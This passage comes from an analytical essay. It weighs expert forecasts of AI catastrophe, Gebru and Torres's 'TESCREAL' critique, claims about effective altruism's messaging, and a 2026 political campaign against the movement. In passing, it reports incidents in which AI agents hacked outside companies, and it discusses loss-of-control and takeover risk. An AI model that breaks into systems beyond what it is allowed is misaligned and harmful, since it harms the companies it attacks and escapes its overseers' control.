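In 2023 the institute brought together 22 participants, some concerned about AI and others sceptical, to find out why such people disagree and what events in the next few years would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. But when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement about this century seems to have been about how quickly events would unfold.

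The institute now runs a standing panel of experts who answer new questions in each round. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. The panel's estimate for a catastrophe involving AI is 2% by 2050, and only 0.3% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which contrasts this with Amodei's 25%. The deadline explains some of the difference from the summit's 25%. If the panel's risk up to 2050 continued at the same rate, it would reach about 6% by 2100:

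1 − 0.98^(74 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.06

That is still only a quarter of the leaders' median.

| Group | Date | Sample | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| AI risk researchers (Bensinger) | May 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers want, no deadline | 30% |
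| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Part of 169 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Part of 169 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned forecasters | 2023 | Part of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
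| Sceptical forecasters | 2023 | Part of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Standing panel of experts | 2026 | Panel members | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |

Differences in wording can explain gaps of two or three times, such as the one between the AI researchers and the AI experts in the tournament, but they can't plausibly explain why the leaders' figure is 65 times the superforecasters'. Those two groups disagree about the risk itself, and each has an obvious weakness in judging it. The leaders chose their work because they were worried. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and for which the past is a decent guide.

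### How the forecasts of progress turned out

Some of the groups' other forecasts can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the institute's expert panel, compares 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

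The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

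Todd's other forecasts were mixed. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast $225 billion for frontier AI by the end of the year, which may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination of fast progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it.

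Experts don't always expect progress to be too slow, so "almost everyone" is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in its own survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They had predicted more for 2025 than Todd did for 2026. Their worst miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they expected 62% and AI scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at AI Impacts' 2016 survey after ChatGPT appeared and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right". Todd attributes part of the recent error to forecasters who doubted that the faster progress of 2024 would last.

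### Why this matters more for timelines than for p(doom)

Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to the researchers' late dates and more to the leaders' early ones. What they imply about catastrophe depends on how much of a person's p(doom) came from their timelines. Leaving other dangers aside,

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI in time) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

A typical leader expects AGI around 2033 and is perhaps 95% sure it will arrive in time to matter this century. If that leader puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, the implied chance once AGI exists is about 26%. If fast progress then makes the leader 99% sure of AGI, the overall estimate rises only from 25% to about 26%, because the leader already expected AGI.

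Sceptics would have to revise their estimates more, but not necessarily by much. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at 0.38% by assuming a 10% chance of AGI this century. Complete certainty that AGI will arrive would multiply that estimate by ten, to 3.8%. To get near 25%, the superforecaster would also have to change their mind about what happens after AGI arrives, and nothing Todd scored is about that. A high score on FrontierMath shows that AI is good at mathematics, but not whether it would try to take over or whether people could stop it.

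Faster progress affects near-term risk much more than risk by 2100. If the leader's chance of AGI by 2030 doubles from 25% to 50%, the chance of a catastrophe from AGI built by then also doubles, from 6.5% to 13%, while the figure for 2100 barely changes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for expecting gradual progress, said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Someone could say that because they now expect AGI sooner, without becoming more pessimistic about the century as a whole.

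Timelines can still affect the second factor, the probability of catastrophe given AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029 instead of 2040, researchers have eleven fewer years to work on alignment and governments have eleven fewer to prepare, so that probability rises. How much it rises depends on what those years would have achieved, which Greenblatt and Habryka couldn't settle. Forecasters also can't build a track record on extinction, because their forecasts can be scored only if it doesn't happen.

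## Gebru and Torres's claim that one ideology, "TESCREAL", lies behind the pursuit of AGI

In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued that optimists and pessimists about AI share a vision of the future, and that this vision drives the race to build AGI. They called it "TESCREAL".

### Seven movements in one acronym

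The letters stand for seven beliefs or communities. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to the idea, defines them roughly as follows:

- transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with much longer lives or new senses;
- extropianism, the belief that humanity should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind;
- singularitarianism, the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon;
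- cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism;
- rationalism, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning and decisions;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism.

Torres explained the origin of the word "TESCREAL" in a 2023 conversation with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* While drafting their paper, they kept having to introduce the same people. Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, expects the singularity, and helped found longtermism. His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Describing every person this way made the paper unmanageable, so they coined an acronym.

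Torres had been a longtermist for years. Gebru, who studies bias in AI, could mostly avoid these ideas until their supporters began funding the companies that dominate her field.

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, on journalists' investigations of its projects and finances, and on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, describes how they divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. California, for example, forcibly sterilised people it considered unfit from 1909 to 1979, and the Nazis copied its programme. The second wave began in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it possible in theory to enhance people within a single generation.

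Eugenics and transhumanism are connected through the biologist Julian Huxley. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells the paper. Modern transhumanists organised in the Extropy Institute from 1988, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active extropians in the 1990s. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" for the book, later co-founded DeepMind. Gebru told Torres that she had expected a subtle connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one.

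Gebru and Torres treat hopes of utopia and fears of extinction as "two sides of the same coin". In both stories, people build a machine with almost godlike powers, which either solves all their problems or destroys them. Many of the people who warn about extinction still think utopia is worth the risk. They can use utopia as a reason to build AGI, and the danger as a reason they should be the ones to build it.

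Gebru and Torres say this race already does harm. A system meant to do everything has no defined job, so engineers can't properly test whether it is safe. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise academic papers and solve maths problems, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Such systems also need a lot of energy and more data than their builders can check. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training AI, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it.

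Gebru and Torres add that companies find it easier to escape responsibility when people think of AI as a being that acts on its own. Meanwhile, Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters. Companies can also present AGI as a safety problem and call themselves safety organisations while building unsafe products. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with clear, limited purposes instead of AGI.

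Most of these harms don't depend on what anyone believes about the distant future. A worker on $1.32 an hour is just as badly paid if the company's founders only want to make money. Galactica also fits the argument poorly, since no Meta executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The ideology matters to the argument only if companies would have built something different without it.

### Shared people and money

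The paper's case combines three claims that need different evidence: that these movements share people and money, that they share ideas, and that most of their members hold the strongest version of those ideas. The third is much harder to show than the first two.

Gebru and Torres have good evidence of personal and financial links between the TESCREAL movements and the companies pursuing AGI. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Thiel, Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn were early backers of DeepMind. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy added $30 million two years later. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a famous EA donor and is now in prison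 for fraud.

The movements' histories also overlap. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) objects that the usual story of EA begins with Peter Singer's 1972 argument about global poverty and leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill gave their movement that name.

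However, accounts of such ties can make them look closer than they are. Globaia's funding table, for example, lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to "xAI", Musk's AI company. According to the note beneath the table, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose executive director advises xAI. The table therefore makes a donor to a safety organisation look like a backer of a company racing to build AGI.

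### Shared ideas and opposite conclusions

Brennan accepts that the people given this label do share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blames people who delay AI for the deaths it could have prevented. But both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers.

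Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that accelerationists differ from doomers mainly in the probability they give to AGI killing everyone. But a difference in probability can completely change what someone should do. Suppose that two people value a technological paradise at 100, extinction at 0, and a world that never builds AGI at 20. If p is the probability of extinction, building AGI is better in expectation when

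(1 − p) × 100 > 20

which is true for any p below 80%. An accelerationist who puts p at 1% should build AGI, and a doomer who puts it at 95% should try to stop everyone from building it. Knowing that both want the same paradise doesn't tell anyone which policy they will support.

In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres also describes the movement in a way that excludes its most famous doomer, Yudkowsky. Torres summarises the movement's conclusion as a duty to build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it, but Yudkowsky wants a decades-long ban. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres much closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to Andreessen.

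People can also fear extinction without hoping for a posthuman utopia. Steve Bannon and Stephen Fry both signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, presumably for reasons other than protecting a future civilisation of digital minds.

The connection with eugenics concerns both origins and present attitudes. Huxley's career helps explain where transhumanism came from, but it is no evidence of what someone who joined EA because of malaria nets believes. California sterilised people by force, whereas modern transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements. Torres replies that such a "liberal" programme would restrict people's freedom in practice.

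As evidence of discriminatory attitudes, Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading extropians ranked races by intelligence. They also cite a 2002 paper in which Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the danger that less intelligent people will have more children than others. And they say that leading figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and intelligence Torres considers racist.

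The evidence closest to EA's institutions is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, candidates could earn points for IQ only above 120, and a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points. People who worked on AI scored highest, and people who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. This suggests that some people at the centre of the movement were willing to rank others by IQ. But ranking candidates is very different from deciding who should have children, and neither this scheme nor a mailing list from 1996 shows how common such attitudes are among members today.

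### Whether members believe the whole bundle

Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. But Brennan complains that Torres often writes as if anyone who believes one of the ideas must believe the rest. Brennan says it is common for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism.

Even if each idea is popular, few people may accept them all. Suppose that 80% of a community accepts each of seven ideas, and that accepting one makes a person no more likely to accept another. The share who accept all seven is

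0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. In a real community the share would probably be higher, because people who like one of these ideas tend to like the others. But even strong longtermism lacked majority support in the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey, and only 27% of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value comes from digital minds or other nonbiological beings. No more than about 27% can have held both views, and transhumanists and cosmists believe a good deal more than that.

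Torres has nevertheless made broader claims since 2024. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA "a dangerous cult", as in an essay the previous December, and describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". The evidence includes Bankman-Fried's fraud and the contrast between leaders' talk of modesty and the luxury around them. Both concern how prominent people behaved, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary members believe. Brennan had already pointed out that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud.

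In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, published in November, Torres (2026) says that in Silicon Valley EA "means" longtermism, and that longtermism is just libertarian transhumanism plus space expansion, built on utilitarian foundations. Torres is also founding an anti-TESCREAL institute and hopes to influence young progressives entering Congress.

Because the claim is limited to Silicon Valley, surveys of the whole movement don't refute it. But the definition of longtermism is too narrow to cover even Bostrom's calculations. One version assumes only a billion biological humans living on Earth for a billion years. Someone could accept that version while opposing human enhancement and having no interest in settling other planets.

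### Guilt by association

Gebru once linked a leading scientist, Yoshua Bengio, to TESCREAL on very weak evidence. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes her tweet saying that he had "decided to FULLY align himself" with it. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. But citing Bostrom doesn't imply agreeing with him, and Thorstad cites him at length in order to disagree. A person can also accept one of Bostrom's arguments without accepting his views on posthumans.

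Torres makes a similar inference about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The November article discusses a *New York Times* profile under a heading that calls Amodei a TESCREAList. According to the profile, Amodei enthused to a friend in 2007 about *The Singularity Is Near*, a book in which Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines. Torres says the profile also covers Amodei's involvement in EA and rationalism, so the case is stronger than the one against Bengio. But these influences don't establish what Amodei believes. Torres was won over by the same book, worked as a research assistant on its sequel, and now rejects its vision.

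Other critics think the label is too crude. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* compares it to the stereotype that everyone from Aberdeen is mean with money. In an earlier interview for the magazine, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius asked Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle. Sirius has long been associated with transhumanism but says his attitude to people who take it too seriously has always been "are you for real?" *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which is itself critical of talk about AGI, warns that AGI's sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, may misjudge what they are criticising.

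Torres also worries about where the movement's thought experiments could lead. In one, Yudkowsky argued that it is better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these.

Gebru has a better example from more than ten years before the 2023 conversation. Someone back from an EA conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a hostile superintelligence would make preventing it the most important task, because so many future lives depend on it. She thought this was ridiculous. Brennan answers that people who devote their lives to AI risk generally expect advanced AI soon and don't rely on one-in-a-billion chances. The AI safety leaders' median estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe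 this century supports Brennan on this point.

Brennan adds that caring about the future needn't mean neglecting present problems such as climate change. Ord gives climate change a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. A longtermist who thought it the greatest extinction risk would have reason to consider drastic measures, perhaps even a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone, so their dispute with Torres over climate change is largely about facts.

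### Gleiberman on EA's two audiences

Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* that EA has had two messages since it began, which would explain why so many people thought of it as a movement against poverty even if its leaders care most about AI. In books and newspaper articles, the public reads about proven charities for the world's poorest people, while leaders and highly engaged members discuss AI and existential risk on online forums. Phrases such as "doing good" are vague enough to cover both, and the credibility of the poverty work attracts recruits, some of whom then move on to AI.

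Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, observed EA's online communities for four years without taking part. She analysed 4,836 texts, about a quarter from three forums and the rest from sources such as organisations' websites and leaders' blogs. She also recovered deleted web pages and followed the movement's funding. She didn't interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with a researcher than with one another.

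For example, she cites MacAskill's 2012 remark that newcomers usually care first about poverty or animals, and that arguments about existential risk often convince them later. She also asked the Centre for Effective Altruism whether it had bought a country house for about £15 million. It asked why she needed to know, and didn't reply after she explained. She eventually obtained the title deeds from the land registry.

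Gleiberman goes further in *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper from the same month, where she calls EA "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists won respectability by emphasising the dangers of AI and biotechnology while still advocating building them. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes her dissertation's finding that global poverty was "merely a stepping stone".

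The 2024 survey's finding that highly engaged members give more weight to longtermist causes fits her account, but it fits more innocent explanations equally well. One student group might hide its interest in AI until members are committed, while another puts AI on the reading list from the start. In both, members might care more about AI the longer they stay, because some find the arguments convincing and others leave. To tell the groups apart, a researcher would need to know what newcomers heard and when, and whether they felt misled.

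Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and core members, and to posts about outreach, so her sample is good evidence that leaders thought about how to present the movement, but much weaker evidence that most members took part in a strategy. Some of the ambiguity would exist even without a plan, because people who agree that they should do the most good can disagree about whether anyone can reliably improve the distant future.

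The interest in AI was not secret either. Gleiberman herself says it was "hidden in plain sight", and 80,000 Hours openly ranked AI first among the world's problems. She quotes Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, complaining in 2020 that people wrongly thought EA was only about donating to proven poverty charities, which suggests that at least some leaders wanted to correct that impression. A critic could still reply that by then the impression had been bringing in recruits for years.

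Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026 counts against the claim that poverty was only a stepping stone, because that is an extremely large sum to spend just to attract people.

### Influence and head counts

Gebru and Torres say that the TESCREAL ideologies "drive the AGI race" even though not everyone involved subscribes to them. Jaiswal reports their argument that billionaires associated with these ideologies have contributed tens of billions of dollars to them, and that this has motivated much funding and research aimed at AGI. Gebru recalls that a decade earlier people with these views were on the fringe of her field, and many researchers laughed at them. She says they are now at the forefront of the field's funding and get in the way of her own work.

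This is a good answer to the objection that few of the people building AGI hold these beliefs. A few founders and investors can determine what a company builds even if most of its engineers have never heard of cosmism. Even a small early investment can have a large influence, because a new company may have few other backers.

The ideology explains the start of the race better than its continuation. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 3% of what OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged, and 0.3% of the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly invested by 2023. ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to invest. To show that the ideology still drives the race, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that investors with no interest in posthumans would have funded different kinds of AI if not for the ideology.

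The answer also limits whom they can blame. If a small group of founders and funders drives the race, critics should examine what Thiel, Musk, Amodei and Open Philanthropy decided and why. They can't then attribute the same beliefs to the 73% of respondents in 2022 who didn't agree that most of the future's value lies in digital minds.

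## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026

In September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies accused effective altruists of trying to slow the race to build AGI, and described them as doomers who steer the AI safety debate from behind the scenes, run Anthropic, and want to control everyone's future. Gebru and Torres, by contrast, blame an ideology shared by much the same people for the race itself.

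### From the first resignations to the White House memo

Some writers had attacked the movement before September. In July, Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* accused effective altruists of regarding a parent's special love for their own child as an evolutionary defect. In August, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) accused them of asking Americans to care less about America, and warned that well over $100 billion pledged to charity could become available once the big AI companies sold shares to the public.

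The argument grew much louder after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) dates his resignation to 8 September. Coxon had spent three years helping to train large models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that two safety researchers at Google DeepMind then announced that they had left too. One of them, Bilal Chughtai, thought humanity might be running out of time to avoid catastrophic harm. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei called for slower development after several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

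Trump responded in a series of posts on Monday 14 September. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", compared them to the Russia investigation and climate change, and called himself the "Hoax Buster" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage in Los Angeles. Trump told thousands of investors and executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

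His officials went further and attacked effective altruism by name. By 15 September the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", Scribner reports. On 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist, captioned "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Mathur (2026) opens *P(doom)* with this post. The next day, in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

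David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, blamed the warnings on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a well-funded network that included EA-linked organisations and former Biden officials and wanted tougher regulation. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop", tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI.

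A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House wrote a memo about EA that circulated there in the week of 21 September. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes its claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but the adviser didn't directly tie any of these to Dario Amodei.

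Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety, according to Curi and Caputo's sources. He had also fallen out with the administration that year. Months earlier, officials had advised against his meeting Trump because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president, one of them told Curi and Caputo.

### Sankar's essay

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. The Free Press published his essay on 14 September. The editors presented it as a counterweight to warnings they had published from Daniel Kokotajlo and the historian Niall Ferguson.

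Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He objects first to its ethics, because effective altruists rank all needs on a common scale and so see no reason to put one country, one species or the present generation first. He then accuses them of claiming the right to decide for everybody else, and compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who believed they had special insight into humanity's future and could force others to comply.

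Someone can believe that a child in Malawi matters as much as a child in Ohio and still want voters to decide what happens with AI, so the accusation doesn't follow from the ethics. The memo has a similar problem, because giving foreigners equal weight doesn't mean putting them first. Effective altruists send money abroad mainly because it does more good there. If saving a life cost $5,500 in Ohio and $50,000 in Malawi, they would have the same reason to give in Ohio. People who take the movement's best-known pledge promise to give at least 10% of their income, which can leave 90% for their families and everything else.

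The memo is more accurate about future people. In Bostrom's calculations, if future people are given equal weight, they outweigh everyone now alive because there could be so many of them. "Future hypothetical people over the living" is a hostile but not unfair summary of strong longtermism. However, fewer than half of the members surveyed in 2022 agreed with strong longtermism.

Sankar also uses Sam Bankman-Fried as a warning that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest, according to Kanchwala. Bankman-Fried promised to give away his fortune to protect humanity from existential risk, then went to prison for stealing billions from his customers. The comparison fits Coxon badly, because leaving Anthropic probably cost him a lot of money. According to a headline in Kanchwala's newspaper, Coxon said he quit before his shares vested. If self-interest is a reason for suspicion, it is also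 a reason to suspect Sankar, since Palantir sells AI to the government.

### Whether effective altruists are doomers

Trump's allies never settled on a meaning for "doomer". If it means anyone who thinks there is a serious chance that AI will destroy humanity, it would cover most of the AI safety leaders polled in February 2026, whose median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment this century was 25%. It would also cover most of the American public, since 63% said in a Politico poll that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (cited in Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

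"Doomer" could also mean someone who expects the worst to happen. Most of the leaders aren't doomers in that sense. This fits what Olvera told the critics in reply, that doomers are only one wing of AI safety.

Much less is known about ordinary members. In the 2024 survey's questions about causes, they rated how high a priority AI should be, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

"I am not an AI doomer," wrote the philosopher Peter Singer, whose essay on global poverty helped inspire the movement, in October (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*). He believes AI can go well, and he also defends the people who warn that it might not. Many effective altruists could presumably say the same, and people who work on alignment for a living have to believe the work might succeed.

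### Whether one ideology drives AI safety

Some of the best evidence for Sankar's claim comes from the movement's supporters. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, quotes Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October, as saying that without EA's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". Singer writes that effective altruists inspired leaders of AI companies to call for a "pacing of the frontier", and links the phrase to an essay by Amodei. If Singer is right, the movement influenced one of the calls for a slowdown that provoked the campaign.

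Compact reports that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, though much of that money had nothing to do with AI. Coefficient Giving, presumably the largest of the six, spent $157 million that year on technical AI safety, about an eighth of the total. It also funds work on AI policy, so the full share for AI is higher. Still, $157 million is a lot for a field with only a few thousand researchers.

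It is much harder to show that EA drives the fear of AI in general. If the Politico result holds for the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, then

0.63 × 260 million ≈ 164 million

of them see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. EA has tens of thousands of followers worldwide. Sankar could reply that a small movement can spread its ideas to millions of people, which is true. But many of those people may simply have read that AI agents were breaking into companies, and nobody needs a theory of future generations to find that alarming. Concern has also crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

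"Unseen" is wrong in any case, since Coefficient Giving publishes its grants and 80,000 Hours is open about putting AI first.

Sacks's suggestion of a psyop needs evidence of coordination, and Basu's account of it contains none. Several resignations in one week might look suspicious, but Josh Engels, the other DeepMind researcher, had left for the testing organisation METR three weeks before he said so publicly. He could equally have been waiting for an agreed moment or have spoken up because Coxon had just shown that people would listen.

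Nobody knows what AI safety would look like if EA had never funded it. Perhaps universities and governments would have taken up the problem later anyway. Proof that EA created the field wouldn't settle whether Trump is right that AI takeover is a hoax. Tobacco companies funded a great deal of research on smoking, and scientists still had to judge it by its methods and results, as they must with research funded by Coefficient Giving.

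### Whether Anthropic's leaders are effective altruists

Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write Claude's constitution, said that EA is "not a theme of the organization".

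The people who doubt them mostly point to history and personal ties. eNCA describes Dario Amodei as "a key figure in EA's early days" who now distances himself from it. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who works at Anthropic. Karnofsky once led Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which Curi and Caputo describe as dedicated to AI safety, though it spent most of its money on other causes. Many of Anthropic's first employees and investors also had ties to EA.

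The Amodeis deny that they identify with EA now, while the memo is about who built its network years ago, so both could be right. It is harder to defend calling Dario Amodei a "founding father", the phrase Curi and Caputo use to sum up how Trump's allies see him. Forlini traces the movement to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, and the published excerpts of the memo don't name any EA organisation that Amodei founded.

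The denials are also weaker evidence than they look. Compact observes that many effective altruists gave up the name after Bankman-Fried's downfall but kept the ideas. Anthropic had another reason to distance itself from the movement in September, because it was preparing to sell shares and a quarrel with the White House could have scared investors. Daniela Amodei's answer is about terminology, so someone who agreed with nearly everything MacAskill has written could still give it.

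But if critics treat every denial as a sign of concealment, nothing the Amodeis say can count against the charge. Daniela Amodei's marriage doesn't establish what she thinks, let alone what her brother thinks. EA also has no membership list that could settle the question.

It is unclear how much of EA's outlook Dario Amodei accepts today, for example whether he thinks the distant future matters most or chooses charities by cost per life saved. But he has publicly stated his view of AI risk, signing the 2023 statement on extinction and putting the chance of disaster at about 25%. Calling him an effective altruist adds little to that, since Musk has given similar odds and nobody in the administration was calling Musk an effective altruist.

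### Whether effective altruists want to control the future

Sankar writes that the people he criticises share only one belief about the future, which is that ordinary Americans shouldn't control it. He thereby concedes that they disagree about nearly everything else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a disciplined vanguard.

Some people in and around EA have made proposals that would take decisions away from the public. Yudkowsky and Soares would require a licence to own more than about ten advanced chips, which fits Sankar's complaint that "the EA crowd is trying to restrict your access" to AI. An essay in Forethought's newsletter fits the complaint even better, because it argues for handing decisions to wise AIs, and humans would then no longer be in charge.

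The evidence on the other side is at least as good. In February, the AI safety leaders most strongly supported more work on the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. People who wanted that power for themselves would be unlikely to ask for more research on how to prevent it. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with strong public support. MacAskill argues against choosing a utopia now and making it permanent.

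Laws can restrict a technology without controlling the future, just as aviation regulators decide which aircraft may fly but don't tell passengers where to go. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be a much larger decision, with consequences for everyone. Sankar has a point that voters should know who is paying to promote such policies, which is a reason for disclosure and open debate. Trump's proposal, whose only safeguard is one president's character, would leave voters with less control than most of the laws that effective altruists support.

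Nobody has a reliable figure for how many members would welcome a handover to AI. A survey could settle much of this by asking whether they would prefer a benevolent AI government to a human one.

### How effective altruists answered

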